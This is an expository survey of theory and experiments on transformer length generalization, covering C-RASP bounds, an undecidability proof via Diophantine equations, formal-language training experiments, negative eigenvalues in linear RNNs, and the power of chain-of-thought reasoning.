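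For finite automata with at most $c$ states, examples of every string up to length $2c - 2$ are enough to identify the language. PARITY needs two states, so a learner that searches through automata with at most two states can identify it from the seven binary strings of length two or less, counting the empty string. Transformers trained on far longer strings fail at PARITY, so whether a set of examples is sufficient depends heavily on the kind of solution the learner tends to find.

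Chen and colleagues also found bounds for simple C-RASP programs. Their one-layer programs accept a string of length $n$ with $k$ 1s if

$$a\,k - b\,n - d > 0$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are whole numbers between $-T$ and $T$, and $a$ is positive. MAJORITY is the case $a = 2$, $b = 1$, $d = 0$. The required length grows at most in proportion to $T^2$. For a restricted class of two-layer programs with $K$ counting conditions in the first layer, it is at most about $T$ raised to a multiple of $K$.

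They then prove that a class of programs has a computable bound exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class are equivalent. Given a bound, an algorithm can decide equivalence by comparing the two programs on every string up to that length. Conversely, an algorithm that decides equivalence can be used to go through all pairs of programs up to a given size, discard the equivalent pairs, and find the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest of these strings is the bound. No algorithm can decide equivalence for context-free grammars, so they have no computable bound. Chen and colleagues left the question open for C-RASP in general.

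### Equations hidden in strings

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that C-RASP has no computable bound either, even for programs of depth two like the one for Dyck-1. The proof relies on Diophantine equations, polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

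Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution. The number of times a letter occurs stands for the value of a variable. To check that $x + y = z$, the program compares the number of z's with the total number of x's and y's. Multiplication is harder because C-RASP can't multiply two counts, so the string has to set out the product in groups. For $2 \times 3 = 6$, with capital letters as markers, the string is

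xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

with the spaces added here for legibility. At every y, the program checks that the z's so far outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that the z's and Z's are equal. Every group must then contain two z's, and with three y's there must be six z's in all. Larger equations break down into additions and multiplications, which the string lists one after another, and the program checks that each variable has the same value throughout.

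If an algorithm could decide whether any two C-RASP programs are equivalent, it could determine whether the equation has a solution by comparing a program that accepts only solutions with one that rejects every input. No algorithm can do this for every equation, so C-RASP equivalence is undecidable. By Chen and colleagues' result, C-RASP therefore has no computable length bound.

In slides about the proof, Yang and colleagues use the equation $x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = w^4$. Its smallest solution in positive whole numbers has $w = 422{,}481$. A string that spells out this solution must contain $w^4$ copies of some letter, or more than $10^{22}$. The program for the equation is short, but on every string too short to spell out a solution, it gives the same answer as a program that rejects every string.

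For each program size, some length is sufficient, because there are only finitely many programs of that size. But no algorithm can take the size and return a length that is always enough, so the required length must grow faster than any function a computer can calculate. The result also covers two-layer transformers that use a fixed number of bits outside attention and more bits inside it as inputs get longer. It does not contradict the bound for two-layer programs, because Chen and colleagues excluded conditions with a fixed offset, such as "at most four more a's than b's".

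### Cases where a bound exists

Computable bounds are possible under further restrictions. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives them for certain one- and two-layer transformers. It shows that for any two such transformers and any long input, there is a shorter input on which each transformer produces nearly the same output as on the long one. For example, when attention averages over the input, a shorter string with similar proportions of each symbol may have almost the same effect. So if the two transformers agree closely on all inputs up to a certain length, they must also agree closely on longer ones. That length increases with the size of the weights, the number of different symbols and the accuracy demanded. Small changes in these transformers' internal computations have only limited effects on their output, so they cannot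 make the exact comparisons that C-RASP uses.

Yang and colleagues bounded the required length for C-RASP+, a version of C-RASP that can check whether counts reach a fixed number but cannot compare one count with another. C-RASP+ can express "at least ten 1s", but not MAJORITY or Dyck-1. It has the same expressive power as transformers that use a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention. The required length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case it is exponential. For example, the number in the condition "exactly 1,000,000 1s" takes only 20 bits to write, but no string of fewer than a million symbols satisfies the condition.

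A learner that needed every string up to an exponential length would need a doubly exponential number of examples. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, reduce this to a single exponential. They prove that if two C-RASP+ programs ever disagree, they disagree on some string with a short description, such as "a million 1s followed by a 0". The learner therefore needs only strings that compress well. The same holds for C-RASP programs of depth one.

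Their result helps explain why transformers fail to extend PARITY to longer strings even when the strings may contain at most 50 1s. A program for this version of the task does exist, because it can list the acceptable counts 0, 2, 4 and so on. But Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the list grows with the permitted number of 1s, so the number of examples in their bound grows exponentially with that number. Checking only whether a string has more than 50 1s takes a much shorter program, and the bound grows polynomially. In their experiments, transformers extended tasks of this sort much better. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since an upper bound on the number of examples does not prove that a learner needs that many.

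The threshold length of Henry and colleagues is also a computable bound: if two of their fixed-precision transformers agree on every string up to that length, they agree on all strings. An automaton that detects disagreements between the two can change state only a limited number of times, so if they disagree on any string, they disagree on one no longer than that limit. For a network with tens of thousands of symbols, however, the formulas give thresholds far beyond any length anyone could test.

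### What finite tests can support

A network's score on short inputs shows that it can handle longer ones only under an assumption about the kind of solution it has learned. Suppose a network classifies every string of up to 30 symbols correctly. If the network and the correct rule both behave like automata with at most 16 states, the network is correct at every length, because two such automata that agree on all strings of up to $2 \times 16 - 2 = 30$ symbols agree on all strings. If they behave like C-RASP programs of a known size, no general formula can determine whether testing up to 30 symbols, or 30 million, is enough.

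The uncomputability result concerns the worst case, and few tasks people care about resemble an encoded Diophantine equation. Even without a general bound, a proof about a particular network can show whether its solution extends to longer inputs, for instance if researchers can recover a program from its weights. Testing on random strings of length 200 is still good evidence about other random strings of that length. For longer strings, the best available evidence comes from experiments in which transformers that succeeded on short strings also succeeded on longer ones when the task had a C-RASP program. These experiments make it reasonable to expect a network trained on MAJORITY to keep working far beyond its training lengths, but this expectation is inductive, and most of the experiments stop at 150 or 500 symbols.

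## Experiments that train networks on formal languages

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested whether a task's place in the hierarchy predicts which architectures can learn it. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, ranging from regular to context-sensitive. Each task turns an input string into an output string, and its level depends on the kind of memory a machine needs to solve it. PARITY is regular because a fixed number of states is enough. Reversing a string is context-free because it needs a stack, where only the top stored symbol is accessible. Duplicating a string is context-sensitive because it needs a tape, where every stored symbol is accessible.

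The researchers compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer, and two recurrent networks with added memory, one with a stack and the other with a tape. Training strings had up to 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500. They scored each network by the percentage of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths. For each architecture and task, they reported the best result from ten seeds and several training settings, and they counted 90 per cent or more as success.

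| Task and level | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With a stack | With a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY (regular) | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string (context-free) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string (context-sensitive) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Sort symbols (context-sensitive) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Tasks solved, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

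Guessing scores about 20 per cent on sorting and 50 per cent on the other three tasks in the table.

The simple recurrent network solved the four regular tasks and no others. With a stack, it also solved three context-free tasks, and with a tape, it solved four context-sensitive tasks as well. The hierarchy therefore predicted fairly well which tasks these three architectures would learn, although none of them learned to multiply binary numbers. It was a poor predictor for the LSTM and the transformer. Both learned to sort, which is context-sensitive but requires only counting when there are few different symbols, and the transformer failed three of the four regular tasks.

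Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformer's position codes caused its failures. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the values in the first layer looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for strings of 150. The researchers tried five ways of handling position, and none fixed the failures.

### Recognizing strings instead of converting them

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that recognize them, but these networks produced output strings. Butoi and colleagues object that the results therefore concern a parallel hierarchy of string-to-string functions, which theorists understand less well. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages, including versions of Delétang and colleagues' tasks. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 weights. They trained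 it on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of up to 500.

Butoi and colleagues also separated two questions. The first is how an architecture tends to extend a rule when nothing guides it beyond the training lengths, which they measured by averaging test accuracy over ten runs. The second is whether training can reach a general solution at all. For this, they used some strings of up to 80 symbols to decide when to stop training, and they reported the best of 40 runs. They call this result "expressivity", but it still depends on training, because there may be weights that give a general solution but that none of the 40 runs found.

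Some rankings changed when networks were tested as recognizers. Delétang and colleagues had found recurrent networks better than transformers at checking whether a string's first and last symbols match. As recognizers, transformers averaged 99 per cent accuracy on this task, LSTMs 83 and simple recurrent networks 60, although the best run of each architecture was perfect.

A network can score well on recognition without doing the task. The addition language contains strings such as 110+01=101, which means 3 + 2 = 5 in binary with the lowest digit first. The best recurrent networks reached 92 per cent, and their errors were accepting correctly formatted strings with wrong sums. A network that only checked the format would make the same errors. A perfect score is therefore much better evidence than a high one that a network is doing the task. No architecture achieved a perfect score except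 on regular languages and MAJORITY.

### PARITY and MAJORITY change places

MAJORITY is one level above PARITY in the Chomsky hierarchy, but transformers learned MAJORITY and failed at PARITY. The table gives Butoi and colleagues' accuracies in per cent; random guessing would give 50.

| | PARITY, average | PARITY, best run | MAJORITY, average | MAJORITY, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 56 | 60 | 97 | 100 |
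| Simple recurrent network | 71 | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| LSTM | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

The transformer's best score on MAJORITY is just under 100 before rounding. Altabaa and colleagues found the same inversion in a separate experiment. Transformers trained on MAJORITY inputs of up to 32 bits remained accurate at 256 bits, while none of 135 runs on PARITY did.

The inversion is specific to transformers. In the best runs, the simple recurrent network did better on PARITY than on MAJORITY, as the hierarchy would suggest. Transformers can solve MAJORITY by averaging, but PARITY is hard for them to learn because of its high sensitivity.

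The argument that Clatterbuck and Sober find in Morgan assumes that an organism with a higher faculty also has the lower ones. If the Chomsky hierarchy were the scale for ranking abilities, these transformers would have a higher ability without a lower one. Either that assumption fails for transformers or the hierarchy is the wrong scale for them.

### Seven theories, nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues asked whether other theories do better. They worked out what seven of them predict for 19 tasks, and proved new results where a prediction was missing. The tasks include PARITY, MAJORITY, binary addition, looking up a symbol by its position, matching one or two kinds of bracket, and finding routes through graphs.

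Their test of length generalization combined three sizes of transformer with nine ways of handling position. With five seeds for each of the 27 configurations, every version of a task got 135 runs. A task counted as "easy" if at least one run scored 90 per cent or more at every tested size up to 256, on a scale where guessing scores zero on most tasks. Three lookup tasks had to be redesigned for this test, which left 16 tasks to compare with the predictions.

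| Theory | Predicts "easy" if | "Easy" predictions that were right | "Hard" predictions that were right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | a finite automaton can do the task without counting in cycles | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| AC0 | fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can do it | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
| TC0 | such circuits can do it with gates that also count and compare | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
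| C-RASP | a program that counts over prefixes can do it | 5 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 13 of 16 |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many small machines can do it in a fixed number of rounds of messages | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | the later part of the input needs only a fixed amount of information about the earlier part | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | average sensitivity grows more slowly than length | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

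Across all seven theories, 27 of 34 "hard" predictions were right, but only 33 of 68 "easy" ones were. Part of this gap arises because ten of the 16 tasks chosen turned out to be hard. Calling every task hard would have given ten correct predictions, as many as the star-free theory and more than TC0. Among the theories with predictions for all 16 tasks, only C-RASP did better.

Another reason for the gap is that TC0 is only an upper bound on what transformers can compute. When transformers fail a task in TC0, the failure is evidence against using TC0 to predict their abilities, but not against the theorem that proves the bound.

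Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were about bracket languages with limited nesting. C-RASP programs exist for these languages, but no transformer could handle the longest strings. The third was about a task in which a network must find the previous occurrence of the string's last symbol and report the symbol that followed it. For "cadba", the answer is d, because d follows the earlier a. Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do this at every length, yet transformers succeeded up to length 256 in 5 of the 27 configurations.

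C-RASP does not capture this ability because its programs move information between positions only by counting, whereas attention can also give more weight to positions whose content matches a query. For a related lookup task, Altabaa and colleagues proved that the size of a C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to $2^m/m$, where $m$ sets the difficulty, while a single attention head needs a width proportional only to $m$. The transformers' success does not contradict the C-RASP theorem, which covers only tasks that a C-RASP program can solve.

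Chaining lookups was much harder. When Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested transformers on inputs of the same length, the networks learned two lookups in a row only at length 8 and never learned three. Every theory that applies to these tasks, except C-RASP, had predicted they would be easy.

### Language models on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues also gave 17 of the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five are older than the strongest language models of late 2026. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples before the test input. The researchers switched off intermediate reasoning, because all seven theories describe a single pass through the network. A task counted as easy if at least one model scored 90 per cent or more on inputs of size 128.

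The language models passed only two of the 17 tasks, deciding whether every bit in a string is 1 and deciding whether a particular connection appears in a list of connections. The small transformers had failed the connection task but learned MAJORITY, which the language models managed only on short strings. Predictions from C-RASP matched 12 of the 17 outcomes and those from TC0 matched four, while predicting that every task is hard would have matched 15. The theories are therefore of little use for predicting which of these tasks a language model can do in one pass. Altabaa and colleagues suggest that training data and the way models divide text into units also matter.

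When GPT-5 could reason before answering, it solved most versions of the tasks up to size 128. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one lookup task. The researchers think the bracket failures probably came from the answer format, which required a list of the possible next symbols after every bracket.

### When the architecture is the obstacle

Expressive capacity has a better record as a predictor for linear recurrent networks. At each step, such a network can only multiply its old memory and add something to it, by amounts that depend on the current symbol:

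$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

This restriction lets a computer process the symbols of a long string in parallel. To compute PARITY, the network needs to store only one number, which starts at 0 and stays the same whenever the network reads a 0. At each 1, the network multiplies the number by −1 and adds 1, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

Two popular designs, Mamba and DeltaNet, could not track whether the number of 1s in arbitrarily long strings was odd or even, because they did not allow negative multipliers. Suppose a network multiplies its memory by 0.5 and adds 1 each time it reads a 1. On a string of 1s, its memory goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. Eventually the steps are too small for the computer's arithmetic to register, and the memory is the same after an odd number of 1s as after an even number.

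Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved that this problem is general in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). A real network's memory is a list of numbers and its multiplier is a matrix, so their theorem concerns the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or reverses certain directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive or zero, a network with finite precision and any fixed number of layers cannot compute PARITY for inputs of every length.

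They then extended the multipliers' permitted range from 0 to 1 to −1 to 1. In Mamba, this meant replacing each multiplier $s$ with $2s - 1$, which requires no extra computation. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Architecture | PARITY | Modular arithmetic |
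|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |

A second theorem also explains why Mamba still does poorly at modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Mamba multiplies each number in its memory separately, and a network that does this cannot count in cycles of three or five, even with negative multipliers. DeltaNet avoids this limit because its matrices mix the numbers in its memory together.

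This is stronger evidence than a comparison across tasks, because the researchers changed what an architecture could represent and kept nearly everything else the same. But it does not explain the transformer's failure at PARITY, since some transformers can compute PARITY with suitable weights.

Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific prediction in *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*. They combined a layer of the original Mamba with a layer of S4D. The Mamba layer can treat 0s and 1s differently but cannot flip its memory. The S4D layer can flip its memory because it allows negative multipliers, but it applies the same multiplier to every symbol, so it cannot flip only at the 1s. They proved that this combination cannot compute PARITY at every length, because a single layer must be able to both treat the symbols differently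 and flip its memory.

In one experiment, the combined network reached 100 per cent accuracy on training strings of 8 bits but only 50 per cent on longer strings. An ordinary recurrent network stayed at 100 per cent on strings of up to 10,000 bits. There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so a lookup table is enough to handle the training length.

Linear recurrent networks are efficient, but *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that their fixed-size memory limits them on tasks that require recalling a lot of the input. The paper also treats negative eigenvalues as important for PARITY.

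### One success in 135 runs

Altabaa and colleagues classed Dyck-1 with unlimited nesting as easy because one run out of 135 succeeded at every tested length. That run was one seed of a medium-sized transformer with no position codes and a marker at the start of the string.

The scoring was too strict for the one success to be luck. After every bracket, the network had to give exactly the set of symbols that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if all these answers were right. The longest strings had 256 pairs of brackets and required 513 answers each. A network that got 99.9 per cent of the answers right, with errors scattered at random, would still fail about 40 per cent of these strings.

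However, without this run, C-RASP's lead would have shrunk from three tasks to one. C-RASP would have matched 12 outcomes instead of 13, while the star-free theory and the rule of calling everything hard would each have matched 11 instead of 10.

A best score also depends on how often researchers try. If each run has probability $p$ of finding a general solution, the probability of at least one success in $k$ runs is

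$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each run has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in five runs and about 93 per cent in 135. So a best score from three runs is not comparable with one from 40 or 135.

Delétang and colleagues chose the best score because it better indicates whether an architecture can learn the right algorithm. That is reasonable for their question, but the best score is a poor guide to how a typical run performs. Averages can mislead too. Butoi and colleagues' LSTMs averaged 90 per cent on PARITY with a standard deviation of 20 points. Eight perfect runs and two at chance would produce these figures, even though no run would have scored near the average.

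Sometimes the best run scores about the same as the typical one. In *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages*, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023) trained networks to recognize strings made of a string *w* written twice. When *w* was up to 11 symbols long, as in training, transformers averaged 99.5 per cent over three seeds. At 12 symbols, they averaged 51.3 per cent with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so all three runs were close to chance. LSTMs fell only from 97.2 to 95.7 per cent.

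Only one of the 135 networks can match Dyck-1 brackets up to the tested length, so whether "transformers learn Dyck-1" is true depends on the training procedure. Training 135 networks and keeping the one that does best on long strings is legitimate, but any claim about the result should mention that long strings were used to choose the network. The success rate matters more to somebody who plans to train a single network, and here it was below 1 per cent across the configurations.

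### What a failed search shows

Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that when an architecture failed, suitable weights might still have existed that their training procedure did not find. Other experiments show how much a failure can depend on the training procedure.

Dyck-1 is again an example. When Altabaa and colleagues trained and tested transformers on strings of the same length, they used only one configuration, with rotary encoding, a common type of position code. These transformers failed at 128 and 256 pairs of brackets, even with up to 65,536 training examples. Yet the one successful network in the other experiment handled 256 pairs after training on strings with at most 32 pairs. It had no position codes, which suggests that the choice of encoding contributed to the failures.

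Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld saw a similar effect with strings of a's, b's, c's and d's in that order, where there must be as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. They trained transformers on strings with up to 50 of each letter. On strings where at least one letter appeared 51 to 100 times, transformers with position codes averaged 7 per cent and those without averaged 92 per cent.

The training signal can matter as much as the architecture. Small transformers did not learn to tell whether a connection appears in a list when the final answer was their only feedback. Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and gave feedback on every connection. With these changes, transformers learned the task at nearly every size, and one configuration worked up to size 256. The architecture could evidently represent the solution, at least up to that size.

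The most striking failure was on PARITY. On strings of 8 bits, with 65,536 training examples, accuracy on the training data ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 per cent across five seeds. There are only 256 such strings, so the networks saw each one many times and still did not memorize the answers. Altabaa and colleagues blame optimization, and conclude that theories based on limits of expressive capacity predicted the failure correctly but gave the wrong reason for it. Transformers do not always fail on PARITY, however, since Hahn and Rofin had 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings. The failure must therefore depend partly on details such as the design of the networks or the budget of 2,048 training steps.

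Ten failed runs are weak evidence that training cannot succeed, because even with a true success rate of 26 per cent, all ten would fail about 5 per cent of the time. For 135 failures, the corresponding success rate is about 2 per cent, but this applies only to the mix of configurations that the researchers tried.

A proof can help identify why a network fails, as Grazzi and colleagues' theorem does for the original Mamba on PARITY. Without a conclusive proof, researchers have to rely on other evidence. In binary addition, for example, accuracy on longer inputs varied widely between seeds and was still improving with more data. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign of a learning problem, and note that others have succeeded at addition by changing the position codes.

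## Language models and written-out intermediate steps

A language model can write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each pass through the network produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then adds that token to the input and runs the network again, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through its layers 1,000 times in sequence. The weights stay the same throughout, but the TC0 bound applies only to a single pass.

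A transformer probably cannot work out the final order of five cups in one pass for lists of swaps of every length. With written steps, it only has to write the new order after each swap. Starting from ABCDE, swapping places 1 and 2 gives BACDE, and then swapping places 2 and 3 gives BCADE. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, however long the list is.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that this kind of feedback makes the transformer Turing-complete. A Turing machine has a fixed set of states and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step it reads one cell, may rewrite it, may change state, and moves along the tape. The transformer simulates the machine with a fixed number of weights, and its only memory is its input and its earlier outputs.

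The proof uses hard attention and fractions of unlimited precision, and the transformer feeds lists of numbers back into itself instead of words from a vocabulary. The transformer also needs position codes. Pérez and colleagues show that without them, it gives the same outputs for any two strings with the same proportions of each symbol, however many steps it takes. For example, it could not tell 10 from 1100, so it could not determine whether a string has an even number of 1s.

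### Simulating a machine by counting

Real language models use soft attention, which makes it hard to work out from a transcript which cell a Turing machine has reached. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating a counter machine instead. A counter machine has a fixed set of states and a few counters, and it can test whether a counter is zero and add or subtract fixed amounts. Given enough time, it can compute anything a Turing machine can.

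The transformer writes down the name of each move the counter machine makes. The latest move determines the machine's current state, and the transcript as a whole determines every counter:

$$\text{value now} = \text{starting value} + \sum_{\text{moves}} (\text{change per move}) \times (\text{times written so far})$$

A program in C-RASP, the counting language used to predict length generalization, can calculate this sum and so determine the next move. For PARITY, one counter starts at the number of 1s. The program writes "take 2" while the counter is above zero and "accept" when it reaches zero. For a string with four 1s, it writes "take 2", "take 2", "accept". With three 1s, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1, no rule applies, and the program rejects. No C-RASP program can compute PARITY in a single pass, so written steps help here even though PARITY is in TC0.

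The same idealized learner that finds C-RASP solutions from short examples also finds these step-by-step solutions. But counting loses most information about order. To check whether a 1,000-bit string is a palindrome, a reader at the midpoint must know the entire first half. There are $2^{500}$, or about $10^{150}$, possible first halves, while ten counts over 500 symbols can take at most about $10^{27}$ combinations of values. Jiang and colleagues prove that C-RASP with written steps cannot recognize palindromes, although it can do any computation on strings that repeat a single letter.

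A special position code restores full Turing completeness by treating the binary digits of a position number as information about earlier positions. The transformer writes filler symbols until the length of the text is a number whose binary digits mark where a given letter occurs in the input. A counter machine can then work on that number. For an input of 100 symbols, the number exceeds $10^{30}$, so the construction proves that Turing completeness is possible but could not be used in practice.

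In the experiments, transformers were trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols for tasks such as recognizing primes and checking multiplications. With numbers written as tallies and no position code, accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols. With binary numbers, accuracy was 100 per cent with the special position code. Without it, accuracy was below 0.5 per cent on inputs just over the training length.

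### How many steps a task needs

The counter program for PARITY writes roughly one token for every two 1s, so its transcript grows in proportion to the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under unique hard attention, no chain of thought for PARITY can grow more slowly than that. If a task had a slower-growing chain, choosing values for a small share of the input symbols, say a tenth, could fix the answer. This is impossible for PARITY because its answer depends on every bit.

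Soft attention can in principle avoid this bound, since Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network computes parity without written steps. In practice, the steps seem to matter because they make parity easier to learn. Each running parity depends on only two symbols, the previous parity and the next bit, so no single pass has to be sensitive to every bit of the input.

Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on shorter chains. On strings of up to 500 bits, the transformers succeeded when the chain included about every third running parity or more. Replacing the steps with dots, which give the network extra passes but no intermediate results, helped much less. The content of the steps therefore matters as well as their number.

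### A bound on what short examples can teach

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show whether training on short chains produces a method that works on long ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) address this question in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They find that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes, every yes-or-no task for which the C-RASP theory guarantees length generalization lies within TC0, however many steps the model writes.

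The argument uses two imaginary people: Alice, who has the input of $N$ symbols, and Bob, who has to write the chain of thought. Bob's rules use the input only through a fixed number of counts and the last few symbols, so Alice needs to send him only those. Each count is a number from 0 to $N$. With three counts and 1,000 symbols, there are about a billion possible sets of counts. Alice's message determines everything Bob then writes, even if he writes a million steps.

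A TC0 circuit can therefore skip the chain. Its gates can compute the counts, and it can then look up the final answer in a stored table with one entry for each possible message. The table grows only polynomially with $N$, so the circuit stays within TC0. Kraus and colleagues extend the argument from C-RASP programs to every solution the idealized learner can settle on. For a task outside TC0, the learner must keep failing on sufficiently longer inputs, however long its training inputs become.

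The stored table weakens this bound. The usual requirement that one fast procedure describe all the circuits does not apply here, so the table may contain any answers, including ones that would take an enormous computation to find. The bound is therefore consistent with the theorem that C-RASP with written steps can do any computation on strings of one repeated letter, since there is only one such string of each length and the circuit needs to store only one answer for it. The bound limits how much information about the input the written steps can use, but not how much computing they can do with that information. The five cups remain a problem, because theorists expect that task to lie outside TC0 even when circuits may store tables.

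### Signposts and logged changes

To simulate a Turing machine, a transformer has to find its place on the tape and then determine what that cell currently contains. Finding the place is hard when symbols repeat, for the same reason that copying a string with repeated symbols is hard. Determining the current content means finding the most recent of several entries for one cell, which C-RASP cannot do either. This is the same difficulty as finding the last symbol other than 2.

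Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving each cell its own token, a signpost, which both the input and the transcript use as an address. The vocabulary then has to grow with the input. They solve the second by having the model record only changes to a cell's value in the transcript, with the old value and the new one, instead of every value written to the cell. The table shows why this helps, using two cells that both start at 0.

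| Values written to the cell | Totals written | Changes logged | Changes up minus changes down | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | three 0s, three 1s | 0→1, 1→0, 0→1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | three 0s, three 1s | 0→1, 1→0 | 0 | 0 |

The written values have the same totals for both cells, so a network that counts them cannot tell which cell now contains 1. Changes must alternate between up and down, so a network can find the answer by counting them, without searching for the latest one.

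*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) develops the version of C-RASP with a growing vocabulary that this proof uses, and finds the same contrast in checking plans. Suppose a plan puts coloured balls into a bag and takes them out. If the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that is not, a checker can tell whether red is in the bag by counting its additions and removals. If the rules allow such redundant actions, the checker has to find the last action that involved red. The paper proves that transformers can learn to check long plans of the restricted kind from short examples, and that some unrestricted planning problems have no program of the required type.

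The idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine when the transcript includes signposts and logged changes. The transcript's length is at most proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of the input.

Kraus and colleagues tested the two devices on three tasks. They trained transformers with 25 million weights on problems of up to 30 symbols and tested them on problems of up to 60. For PARITY, the logged format, which switches between "even" and "odd" once for each 1 in the input, worked up to double the training length, while an ordinary step-by-step format failed. Signposts clearly improved the evaluation of true-or-false formulas. For permutations of five objects, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding logged changes improved the results further. The researchers reported the three seeds that did best on a validation set that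 included long inputs, so training can reach these results, but they may not be typical.

The same ideas helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When the prompt's worked examples used numbers as signposts, the models generally did better on formulas and permutations, especially longer ones. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables after many lines of code, without writing out their reasoning. They did much better when a comment on each line gave the variable's old and new values.

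### Learning the steps by gradient descent

The guarantees so far are for the idealized learner. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer without position codes, trained by gradient descent, learns with written steps to track an object through permutations of five or more places. This is essentially the cups task, so it lies outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ.

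Each problem is a chain of statements such as "$x_1$ is $x_0$ after action $g_1$" and "$x_2$ is $x_1$ after action $g_2$", along with the value of $x_0$. The transformer writes the value of $x_1$, then $x_2$, and so on. At each step, attention has to find the latest value and the statement that uses it, and the small network has to apply the action. Training first fits the small network on one-step problems, then holds it fixed and fits attention on two-step problems.

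How far the network can go beyond its training length depends on the actions in the chain. On a dial with six positions, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. Attending to the wrong statement usually gives the wrong answer, so training makes attention very precise and the network can handle much longer chains. With five cups, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move a given cup from place 1 to place 3. About one in five wrong statements would still give the right answer, so training can reach a low error while attention remains somewhat spread out. Longer problems contain more irrelevant statements, which take more of the attention, so the network handles only a fixed multiple of its training length.

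Self-training extends this range. The network labels problems twice as long as those it trained on, trains on its own labels, and repeats. Networks trained on 5-step chains were almost perfect at 160 steps for the dial but did poorly on long chains for permutations. After further training on self-labelled chains of 10, 20 and 40 steps, the permutation network was also almost perfect at 160. It had to rely on its own earlier answers, and a chain counted as correct only if every answer was right.

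This is consistent with the TC0 bound of Kraus and colleagues, which concerns a single method that works at every length with the same fixed set of symbols. Yu Huang and colleagues use a separate name for every variable in a chain, so each name marks a place in the chain. The number of names therefore limits how long a chain the network can handle, and a longer chain needs a new network with a larger vocabulary.

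| Result | Vocabulary | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, without the special position code | Fixed | The idealized learner finds any computation on strings of one letter, but not palindromes |
| Kraus and colleagues, bound | Fixed | Yes-or-no tasks with guaranteed length generalization lie within TC0 |
| Kraus and colleagues, repair | Grows with the input | The idealized learner finds a simulation of any Turing machine |
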